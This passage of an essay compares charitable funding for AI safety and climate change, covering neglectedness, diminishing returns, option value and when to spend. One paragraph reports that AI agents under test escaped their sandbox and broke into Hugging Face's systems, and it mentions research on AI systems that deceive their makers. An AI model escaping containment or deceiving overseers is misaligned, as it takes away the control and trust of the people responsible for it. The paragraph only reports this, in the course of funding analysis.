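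Choosing a starting probability of catastrophe is just as hard. A sceptic can point out that people have feared many new technologies and none has caused human extinction. Someone more worried can reply that AI more capable than people would be unlike any of those technologies. The history of earlier technologies justifies starting with a low probability, but it becomes less relevant as AI becomes able to do more of what people do.

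A funder should also shrink the estimates for both risks. Estimates of the chance that warming leads to a global collapse are as speculative as many estimates about AI, and so is a confident claim that this chance is almost zero. But a funder should not shrink the same estimate twice. For example, the superforecasters who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI had already allowed for how rarely such predictions come true.

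## Compare what the next dollar achieves

A donor who has settled on a probability and a size for each catastrophe still needs to know how much of the expected loss another dollar would prevent. People who compare charitable causes usually break this down into scale, tractability and neglectedness. **Scale** is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. **Tractability** is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. **Neglectedness** is how little effort the problem already gets, which matters because an extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget. In these units, the three multiply together:

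good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra dollar)

Suppose one problem will cause $100 billion of damage and gets $10 billion of effort, while another will cause $10 billion of damage and gets $100 million of effort. If 1% more effort would prevent 0.1% of the damage in both cases, an extra $1 million would prevent $1 million of damage from the larger problem and $10 million from the smaller one.

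A problem's small budget isn't enough to justify a gift, though. Some problems get little money because nobody has found anything useful to do about them, and their tractability term is close to zero.

### What people spend on climate change

Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024, about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide, according to *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026). *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports that foundations gave $6 billion of that, 30% more than in 2023 and more than twice as much as in 2020. The uncertainty in the total therefore comes from individuals' gifts, which are harder to trace.

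Investment is more than a hundred times larger. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) counted $2.0 trillion in 2024 and estimated $2.06 trillion for 2025. Governments, public banks and state-owned companies provided about $0.75 trillion of the 2024 total, and private banks, companies and households about $1.2 trillion. The count covers the full cost of new projects and purchases that cut emissions or help people adapt to warming, including about $330 billion that households spent on things like electric cars and heat pumps. Only $64 billion went purely to adaptation.

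The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts different categories of investment. Its *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) forecasts $2.2 trillion of investment in 2026 in renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, low-emission fuels, efficiency and electrification.

People would spend much of this money even if nobody cared about the climate. For example, when a family buys an electric car because it is cheap to run, the car's full price counts toward the total. Nearly 95% of the spending on cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings, while industry gets $29 billion and farming, forestry and fisheries together get $21 billion. A donor who looked only at the $2 trillion total would miss these gaps.

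### What people spend on AI safety

AI safety means research and policy work that aims to stop AI from causing serious harm. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, lists the main donors. Its entries add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 figure comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The figure also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. By November, the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

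The bulletin counts some money twice, because donors give to each other's funds, and several 2026 entries are targets. Many grants also cover more than one year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the foundation's commitments to technical safety, security and training at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure probably includes more than $70 million that the research group Redwood will spend over two years, and $68 million that Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, will spend over three years. Spending is therefore growing more slowly than commitments.

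Government and company spending is harder to add up. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of over £27 million, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. The largest omission is the research AI companies do on their own systems. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

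Climate philanthropy in 2024 was 20 to 32 times as large as the bulletin's total for AI safety in 2025, but only 6 to 10 times as large as the total expected for 2026. AI safety is still more neglected than climate, but anyone relying on figures from even a year ago will overstate the gap.

### The money that may be coming

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the promise at $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the company's last private share price, and noted that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders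 agree. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard reports, but the company's main example of how it might use the money is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

In a widely quoted forecast, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for charity. Paying out 10% a year would produce $37 billion, as The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* explains. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* doubts the 10% rate, because in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave only about 1% or 1.5% a year. At those rates, the $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year.

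These forecasts cover every cause, and many likely donors care about global poverty or animal welfare. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would add $1.85 billion a year and double this year's total. If donors pay out only 1.5%, the same share would add less than $0.3 billion.

Some donations from Anthropic employees could miss the action deadline. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors a tax deduction immediately and let them choose charities later. Fortune (2026) reported that these accounts pay out about a quarter of their assets each year. At that rate, 44% of a gift would reach charities within two years and 76% within five.

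The new money also depends on the share prices of AI companies. The Next Web points out that a fall in those prices would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just when the checks might matter most. That is a serious problem if prices fall because of an accident, but less serious if they fall because AI progress has slowed, since the deadline is then probably later too.

### Why the next unit is worth 1/R

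The 1/R rule that Cotton-Barratt applied to problems of unknown difficulty follows from a simple assumption about their cost. Here R is all the effort that a problem will receive before its action deadline. Suppose that making AI safe could take anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion of work, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the true cost. The chance that R is enough is then:

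chance of success = log₁₀(R / lowest possible cost) / k

Here k is the number of factors of ten in the range, 3 in this example. Raising R from $10 billion to $20 billion adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion also adds 10 points, but costs ten times as much. The gain from one more unit is 1/(2.3kR), which is proportional to 1/R.

The width of the range matters much less than R. Spreading the possible cost over six factors of ten instead of three only halves the value of the next unit. Cotton-Barratt therefore left k, which depends on that width, out of his comparison of early and later AI. His medians were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for the relevance of present work and 10 for eventual resources, which multiply to 3.3.

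Those medians come from very few guesses, all made in 2015. Eight colleagues estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the others with no discussion. The combined result ranges from 0.12 using the lowest answers to about 150 using the highest, so 3.3 is only a rough guide.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early AI because they would look foolish if it came late. A scenario that gets little work for that reason has a low R, so the next unit of work on it is more valuable.

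### When work attracts more work

The direct model assumes that a project today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes instead that work on each problem grows exponentially, and that adding 1% to the work done so far makes every later total 1% larger.

With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase does the same good whether the total is large or small, so the date of the deadline drops out of the calculation. The value of a unit now depends on how much work people have already done, because a unit adds a larger percentage to a small total. The median guess was that the later case had received three times as much work as the early one:

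0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Work on the later case is therefore about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

The probabilities have changed a great deal since then. His early period ends in 2035, and Ord's 2026 dates imply about a 39% chance that transformative AI arrives by then and a 40% chance that it arrives in the following fifty years. The ratio of probabilities is therefore about 1 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, early work is worth 15 times as much as later work in the direct model and 3 times as much in the growth model. But the other medians are also out of date. The early period now has only nine years left, and Coefficient Giving has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years.

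Recent funding gives only weak support for the growth model. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were long-established in the field, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, but it attributes this mainly to rapid progress in AI and the prospect of new donors. If AI progress drives the growth, the money would have come anyway, and the direct model is closer to the truth. Work may still attract people, and a researcher who trains others adds to the effort available later.

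### The same formula for AI and climate

Cotton-Barratt's appendix extends the direct model to any two risks. If present work is equally relevant to both and k is the same, the comparison becomes:

value of an AI dollar / value of a climate dollar = (probability of the AI problem / probability of the climate problem) × (R for climate / R for AI)

The nearest available figures for the probabilities are 9% for an AI catastrophe this century and 0.1% for an existential climate catastrophe. The first combines Ord's dates for AI's arrival with a 10% chance of catastrophe after arrival, and the second is Ord's estimate. Both are only stand-ins, because they give the chance of failing to solve each problem, which is lower than the chance of facing it.

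R for AI depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose the field has received $2 billion so far and will receive another $2 billion a year. R is then $8 billion if AI arrives in 3 years, $20 billion if it arrives in 9, and $102 billion if it arrives in 50. On Ord's dates, the periods these cases represent have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%. The next dollar's value depends on the average of 1/R, not on 1 divided by the average R. The earliest case therefore supplies 57% of the value despite its 20% probability, because so little other money would arrive in time.

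For climate, the table adds up 25 years of spending and excludes past spending. Each row uses a different definition of which spending counts toward R.

| Climate effort that counts | R for climate | Value of an AI dollar, if a climate dollar is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All climate investment, at $2 trillion a year | $50 trillion | 220,000 |
| All climate philanthropy, at $15 billion a year | $375 billion | 1,600 |
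| A niche with $30 million a year that could remove a tenth of the risk | $0.75 billion | 33 |

The first row is not credible because R should include only effort that does the same job as the next dollar, and a household's new car does not replace research on how to pass a carbon tax. The third row is closer to the choice a careful donor faces, although the "tenth of the risk" is invented and probably generous.

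If research on AI risk inside companies and governments does the same job as charitable research, and makes the total effort five times as large, every figure in the last column falls to a fifth. Replacing 9% with the superforecasters' 0.38% divides the figures by another 24. With both changes, an AI dollar is still worth about 14 times as much as a dollar of average climate philanthropy, but a dollar in the climate niche is worth between three and four times as much as an AI dollar. A donor who is sceptical about AI risk and knows of an unusually neglected climate project could therefore reasonably choose that project, even if the goal is to prevent existential catastrophe.

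### Whether returns are really logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change his conclusions substantially. If the value of the next unit falls as 1/R^β, then β = 1 corresponds to logarithmic returns.

| How success rises with effort | β | Early AI work relative to later work |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0 | 0.3 |
| With the square root of effort | 0.5 | 1.0 |
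| With the logarithm of effort | 1 | 3.3 |
| More slowly still | 1.5 | 10 |

The logarithmic assumption makes sense when the cost of a solution could lie anywhere within a huge range. Cotton-Barratt recommends modelling the difficulty directly when people have a better idea of it, as they do for most climate work. Warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, so avoiding a tonne does almost as much good after a billion tonnes of cuts as before them. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, a project that avoids a tonne for $100 returns $2 of benefit per dollar, and one that avoids a tonne for $5 returns $40. The value of a climate dollar in the recoverable account depends on the cost per tonne and on whether someone else would have paid for the cut anyway.

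### What climate grants have achieved

The history of clean energy is almost the reverse of the 1/R rule. Abraham and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity fell by about 90% for solar panels and 70% for onshore wind, and the cost of battery storage fell by 93%. A dollar now buys about ten times as much solar power as it did in 2010. Early subsidies and investment helped start this fall in costs and so made later dollars go further, although some of the fall would probably have happened without them.

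This success is a poor reason to give money to solar farms today. Private investors now build them for profit, so a donation would often replace money that was coming anyway. The best opportunities are now in technologies that are still expensive and in policies that direct much larger sums.

*Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*, by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, describes one such policy grant. In 2025, the American government was considering cuts to the Loan Programs Office, which lends to new energy projects. Founders Pledge gave $1 million to a group that coordinated eight right-of-centre organisations to defend the office. Congress kept it and created a new financing programme with $1 billion of funding authority. If the grant raised the chance of this outcome by just one percentage point, its expected effect was $10 million of funding authority.

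That calculation shows why policy grants can be so cheap, but it is weak evidence that this one was. The account comes from the funder, and nobody knows what Congress would have done without the grant. A dollar of lending authority is worth less than a dollar of emissions cuts. The law that saved the office also slashed funding for renewables, which shows how easily governments can undo earlier successes. In the fund's diagram, a grant leads to advocacy, which leads to a new policy, then a change within the country, and finally a worldwide effect. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole chain works about 6% of the time.

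A grant can also change a market directly. In a conversation published by the Packard Foundation, Helen Mountford, the head of ClimateWorks, described a philanthropic project in India that helped a state-backed company combine orders for fans that use half as much electricity as standard models. Bulk buying cut costs by up to 30%, and the efficient fans' market share tripled. This evidence is easier to check than a claim about influence over Congress, though it too comes from a funder.

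Large climate budgets can still leave important work short of money. According to Founders Pledge, all right-of-centre climate groups in the United States together received only about $30 million a year in late 2024, less than a tenth of the budget of some individual left-of-centre groups. Emerging economies will produce most future emissions, but Menon and Dooley report that more than 70% of the foundation money aimed at a single country or region goes to the United States and Europe.

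### What AI safety grants have achieved

The clearest recent example of what funding achieves in AI safety is the investigation of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside researchers, including Redwood's chief scientist, who spent six days at its offices with two people from the evaluation group METR. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood about $36 million the previous November. Without philanthropic support, fewer independent researchers would have been ready to do this work.

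The investigation shows that grants can pay for expertise, but it does not show how much they reduce the chance of catastrophe. The results of a climate project can often be measured in tonnes of emissions, or at least in kilowatt-hours. Redwood has produced influential research on how to use AI systems safely even if they try to deceive their makers, but nobody can measure how much safer this research will make future systems. The evidence for AI governance grants is weaker still, because a grant helps only if it changes a rule and the rule then changes what companies do. Many of the largest grants are also too new to judge, including the $160 million that Coefficient Giving announced in 2026 for Resolution, an alignment research organisation.

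There is better evidence on whether the field can use more money. A small programme called grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million to 33 projects in July 2026. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million.

For larger funders, people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. The number of experienced researchers can't triple in a year as commitments can, so some of the extra money will go into higher salaries for existing researchers. For the next year or two, that would make returns diminish faster than the logarithmic model implies. Spending on computing is less limited because experiments can use more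 computing immediately, and training programmes can enlarge the field if their graduates arrive before the deadline.

The shortage of staff also affects who should give. A small donor with the expertise to assess a $30,000 project could do more good by funding it directly than by giving the money to a large foundation whose staff don't have time to read the application.

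## Choose between acting now and waiting

A donor who can't find a good grant this year can save the money, and a student who doesn't know which problem matters most can keep studying. Waiting makes sense if the money or the work will do more good later, even after allowing for the chance that the deadline for acting passes first.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out part of the value of waiting. Fisher's *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the argument using a piece of wild land that its owner could develop now or in a second period. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much good it would do in the long run, but the owner will find out before the second period begins.

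Suppose that in the second period a developed site would be worth 100 more than wild land if things go well and 60 less if they go badly, with equal chances. The average is 20, so an analyst who looks only at averages would develop. An owner who waits will develop only in the good case, and so gets 100 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 50. The extra 30 is the **option value**, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known:

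option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E means the average over all the possible outcomes. In the first term the owner chooses after learning the outcome, and in the second term the owner chooses before learning it. The difference can't be negative, because an owner who knows more can always make the same choice as one who knows less. Developing at once is right only if having the site in the first period is worth more than 30. All of this holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

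According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the argument applies only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. Waiting would gain the owner nothing if they learned nothing in the meantime. If developed land could return to its wild state at no cost, the owner could build now and change course later.

### Irreversible choices on both sides

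Acting early can sometimes keep more options open than waiting. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy that work in opposite directions. If a law makes a power company scrap its machines, the company can't recover the money it spent on them, which is a reason to wait for better information. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early, since people can relax a policy more easily than they can remove the gas.

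Pindyck's simplest model shows how large the first effect can be. A government can end emissions permanently at a cost that it can never recover, while the damage from each unit of pollution rises and falls at random. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the damage avoided is worth as much as the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the damage avoided is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost. If damage has no upward or downward trend:

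γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the damage varies from year to year. If r is 4% and σ is 20%, γ is 2, so the benefits must be twice the costs. If σ is 10%, they must be 1.4 times the costs.

The lifetime of the pollutant also matters. At the same 4% discount rate, a gas that disappears at 5% a year would have to do twice as much damage each year as one that disappears at 0.5% a year to justify the same policy. This version of the model is weighted against early action because it assumes that none of the cost can be recovered and that damage rises linearly with the amount of gas, without tipping points.

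Economists haven't agreed on whether the risk of irreversible climate damage outweighs the risk of wasted investment. Kolstad (1996) describes a choice in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* between emitting too little and investing too little in equipment that might be wasted. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) argues that early action has an option value if there is any chance that the irreversibility of climate change will matter. Sims reports in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage.

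Whether to act now or wait probably depends on who is deciding. A government that orders a country to replace its power stations should take sunk costs seriously, though a power station lasts for decades and the carbon it emits stays for centuries. A donor who pays for research or a policy campaign risks only the grant.

Releasing AI can also be hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that society should adopt a technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. Faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

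Option value is therefore a reason to deploy AI slowly, but not to spend slowly on AI safety. Safety research helps people learn about the risks and can make later deployment less dangerous.

A slower approach also has drawbacks. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and considers the timing only from the standpoint of the people it would affect. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to identify conditions under which a later pause reduces total risk more than an earlier one. But if the pause would bring more safety research, starting it later delays that research.

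### When the deadline may pass first

The standard option-value argument assumes that the choice will still be available later. An action deadline removes that guarantee. Let p be the chance that the deadline passes while someone waits, and let m be how effective the later work would be as a multiple of work done today. Waiting is better if:

(1 − p) × m > 1

If the deadline has a 1 in 5 chance of passing during the wait, m must be more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the later work has to be more than 25% more effective to justify waiting. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving within five years. Christiano's 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within one year would require a gain of more than 50% from a one-year wait.

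Suppose a donor has $10 million and knows of two research programmes, only one of which can work, but can't tell which. Giving all of it to either one now has a 50% chance of choosing the right programme, so on average $5 million is well spent. If the donor will know the answer in five years and there is an 80% chance that funding the right programme then will still be in time, waiting raises the average to $8 million. If waiting would raise the donor's confidence only from 50% to 60%, with the same 80% chance of being in time, the average would be $4.8 million, so giving now would be better.

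A small test could be better than either acting now or waiting. If the donor spends $1 million on an experiment that gives the answer in a year, the remaining $9 million has about a 96% chance of arriving in time on Ord's dates, so an average of $8.6 million arrives in time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) recommends that companies adopting AI consider this kind of choice. It also repeats a warning that a sequence of decisions is not automatically an option. The person waiting must have a real right to act later and a real decision to make then. A donor who saves money without deciding what would prompt them to spend it may keep postponing.

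The 25% figure is a minimum for AI, because waiting misses the cases in which extra work is most valuable. In the earlier calculation, 57% of an AI dollar's value came from cases of arrival within five years, so a dollar that misses those cases keeps 43% of its value. To make up for that, it would have to do 2.3 times as much good in the remaining cases.

### The cost of delay for climate

Climate work loses value when it is delayed, even if no deadline passes. Suppose a policy would cut emissions by a million tonnes a year until 2056, when the country would have stopped emitting anyway. Starting in 2026 avoids 30 million tonnes, while starting in 2031 avoids 25 million. The later policy would have to cut 20% more each year to avoid the same total.

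This is close to the 25% that AI work needs over the same five years, although much of the harm from those tonnes would come generations later. Delaying AI work might do no harm or might lead to the loss of everything, while delaying an emissions cut is certain to do some smaller harm. Five more years of global emissions at today's rate would add about 0.09°C of warming.

Falling prices are the best argument for waiting. The cost of solar power fell by 90% between 2010 and 2024, an average of 15% a year. At that pace, somebody who waited five years could buy more than twice as much for the same money. But early buyers helped bring the price down, so the gain might have disappeared if everyone had waited. A donor can reasonably put off buying a technology that is already getting cheaper, but has less reason to put off supporting one that still needs its first customers.

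### How much a country should spend each year

A country can also choose how to spread its spending over the years before a deadline. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a country that faces a single risk of extinction from AI, T years from now. Until then, the country can spend part of its GDP each year to reduce the risk. The paper's main calculation counts only people who are already alive.

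He compares the problem with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led people in the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP. For AI, he starts by assuming a 1% risk of extinction, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and spending a second year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left. He values the remaining life of an average American at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.

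The table gives his results for different dates. The totals come from multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years.

| Years until the risk falls | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Total, in years of GDP | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.85 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.58 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.04 | 0.62% |

With a nearer date, the country spends more each year but less in total. With five years left, it spends about two fifths as much as it would over twenty, and ends up with more risk. The extra years make up for investing less in each one. Spreading the cost also hurts less, because giving up a second tenth of your income is harder than giving up the first.

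In Jones's model, a country should spend nothing if:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP. With his central assumptions and ten years left, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. It falls below 1 if the spending is only a fifth as effective, if people can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random. The best rate averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

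The model counts the reduction in risk from all T years of spending, but counts the consumption people give up as if it lasted only one year. In the ten-year case, the spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. It costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person at Jones's figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person.

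If every year's cost counts, the condition for spending nothing no longer depends on T. The central case then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the country should spend nothing on a 1% risk. Large budgets are still worthwhile for a 5% risk, which is about what Ord's dates and a 10% chance of catastrophe imply for the next twelve years. The best rate is about 17% of GDP a year if the risk is five years away, 8% if it is ten and 1.5% if it is twenty. A nearer date still raises the yearly rate but no longer lowers the total, which is about 0.8 years of GDP if the risk is five or ten years away and 0.3 if it is twenty.

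Both versions depend heavily on how much the spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley assumed that $400 billion spent on several risks would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's central case, the same sum spent by the United States would cut it by only about 0.005 points. In his formula, the first billion dollars is also hardly more effective than the thousandth billion, which would be surprising in a field as small as AI safety. The formula is therefore more useful for timing a huge national programme than for estimating the value of the next grant.

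### Which work should come first

Time raises a different problem because people can't save this year's working hours to use in ten years. They can only choose which kind of work to do first. In his 2014 essay on the timing of labour, Ord describes one reason to delay some work and four reasons to do other work early.

Ord calls the reason to wait "nearsightedness". A distant threat is hard to see clearly, so people may choose the wrong problem or solve one that others would have solved anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

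Course setting, by contrast, is best done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction improves all the work that follows. Self-improvement is also better done early, because someone who gains a skill or makes an organisation more efficient can then benefit from it for longer.

Growth means using labour to get more labour later, for example by recruiting people or raising money. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. If the number of people grows by 20% a year, that takes about 25 years, and after five years the same hour would have produced only two and a half hours. Growth also slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

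The last reason to start early is serial depth, which means that research has to proceed in stages. When it does, adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this reason, because examples from business suggested that starting a couple of years early might be enough.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the direct research for later. At the time, surveyed experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or attracts other researchers to the field. He later added a second exception, after Cotton-Barratt pointed out that direct work is a hedge against a risk that arrives while few people are working on it.

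That decade is over, and Ord's median date for transformative AI is now twelve years away. His reasoning therefore supports direct work on AI much more strongly than it did in 2014, because researchers can study systems that already exist and recruitment has less time to produce results. Nearsightedness was never a strong reason to delay cutting emissions, since scientists already know how carbon dioxide affects the climate, but it is a better reason to wait before designing sea walls for 2200.

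In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises people to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, when they are least prepared, by giving that possibility somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies. He argues against waiting until the date is clear, because it probably won't be clear until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be possible. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more. People who already work on AI risk may have gone further and bet on an early date.

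Ord therefore wants that community to keep some slow projects, such as founding a research field, writing a book or training students. He first heard of AI governance ten years ago from one of its founders, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. A book takes about five years to have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that when someone's best option, ignoring AI's arrival, would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time once they account for that arrival.

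The 80% figure is too high if extra help matters most in the early cases. Under the assumptions that gave a dollar saved for later 43% of its value, the book would also keep only 43% of its value. It could still be the right project for someone whose book would do three times as much good as their next-best option.

A late arrival would also change which projects are useful. Ord points out that if AI arrived in 2035, the United States would have a different president, and perhaps there would be different leading companies and a different balance of power between the United States and China. Projects that depend on today's politicians or leading company are a poor way to prepare for that case. He also advises against making claims now that would discredit the field if AI took longer to arrive.

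### When to spend an endowment

Money, unlike labour, can grow if it is invested. Returns that come from economic growth give a donor no reason to wait, because recipients will be richer by then and gain less from each pound. But a patient donor also earns the part of the interest rate that comes from other people's impatience. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* therefore argues that patient donors should usually invest and give later. If impatience adds 1% a year to investment returns, money saved for a century will do about 2.7 times as much good as it would today.

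A 1% yearly chance of losing the opportunity would cancel that gain. Ord's dates imply a 4.4% chance each year for the next five years that transformative AI arrives, so patience alone doesn't justify saving money meant for AI safety. Even the full investment return of 5% a year grows money by only 28% in five years, slightly more than the 25% needed for AI work and the 20% needed for the climate policy. That growth falls far short if early AI work is the most valuable, or if the cheapest emissions cuts are gone by then.

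The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known supporter of patient giving. His paper *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) studies donors who fund the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, impatient donors pay for the early years and patient ones save their money for later. The impatient donors have an advantage because they can spend first and leave others to fund the later years. A patient donor with a tiny share of the total money can do many times more good by spending at their own pace than at an impatient donor's pace.

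The argument for waiting is strongest when other donors spend too much of their money early. If Ord is right that the AI safety community may be betting on an early date, a small donor could do well by saving for a later one. But an AI catastrophe could prevent the money from ever helping anyone, an objection that 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* raises along with the possibility that future people will be too rich to need the gift. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* accepts that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

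Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model for AI in particular. In Cook and Corlouer (2022), *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a single funder divides money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Together, the research and influence determine how prepared the world is. The funder chooses yearly spending to maximise:

chance of success = sum over t of (chance that AGI arrives in year t) × (chance that it goes well, given how prepared the world is in year t) × e^(−dt)

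Here d is a discount rate of 2%, which mainly accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the work useless. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, so extra preparation does little at first, then a great deal, and then little again. A funder with too little money to reach the steep part of the curve may do better to save until it has enough, while a rich one should spend quickly to get there.

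The table gives the share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Where the table gives a range, the article contains slightly different figures.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

At the time, funders concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best schedule improved the result by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030, but by less than 2% for the hardest problem and a median of 2050. The best schedule usually did 5 to 15% better than spending only the investment returns. A warning shortly before AGI arrived would help much more, improving the result by 56% if funders could spend 20% of their money in the final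 year. Expecting such a warning also made it better to spend faster beforehand.

These numbers come from about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on an input. The model leaves out research that other people pay for, which the article calls its biggest weakness. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. Another danger of saving is that the money can be lost. More than half of the wealth the model counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the article came out.

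Expecting AGI too late is a worse mistake for a funder than expecting it too early. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) considers a funder who is almost certain that AGI is some way off and then becomes convinced that it is near. Changing the spending schedule in response improves the result by 40%, compared with 20% for a funder whose belief changes in the opposite direction.

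Ord's median is now 12 years away, which is between the 8 and 18 years that remained until the 2030 and 2040 medians when Cook and Corlouer wrote. For a problem of medium difficulty, that suggests spending between 12% and 30% of an endowment each year. At 20% a year, ignoring investment returns, half the money would be gone in about three years. Many foundations spend much less each year. Staff time already limits AI safety grantmaking, so a foundation that wanted to spend this quickly should probably hire grantmakers first.

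## Account for how each risk changes the other

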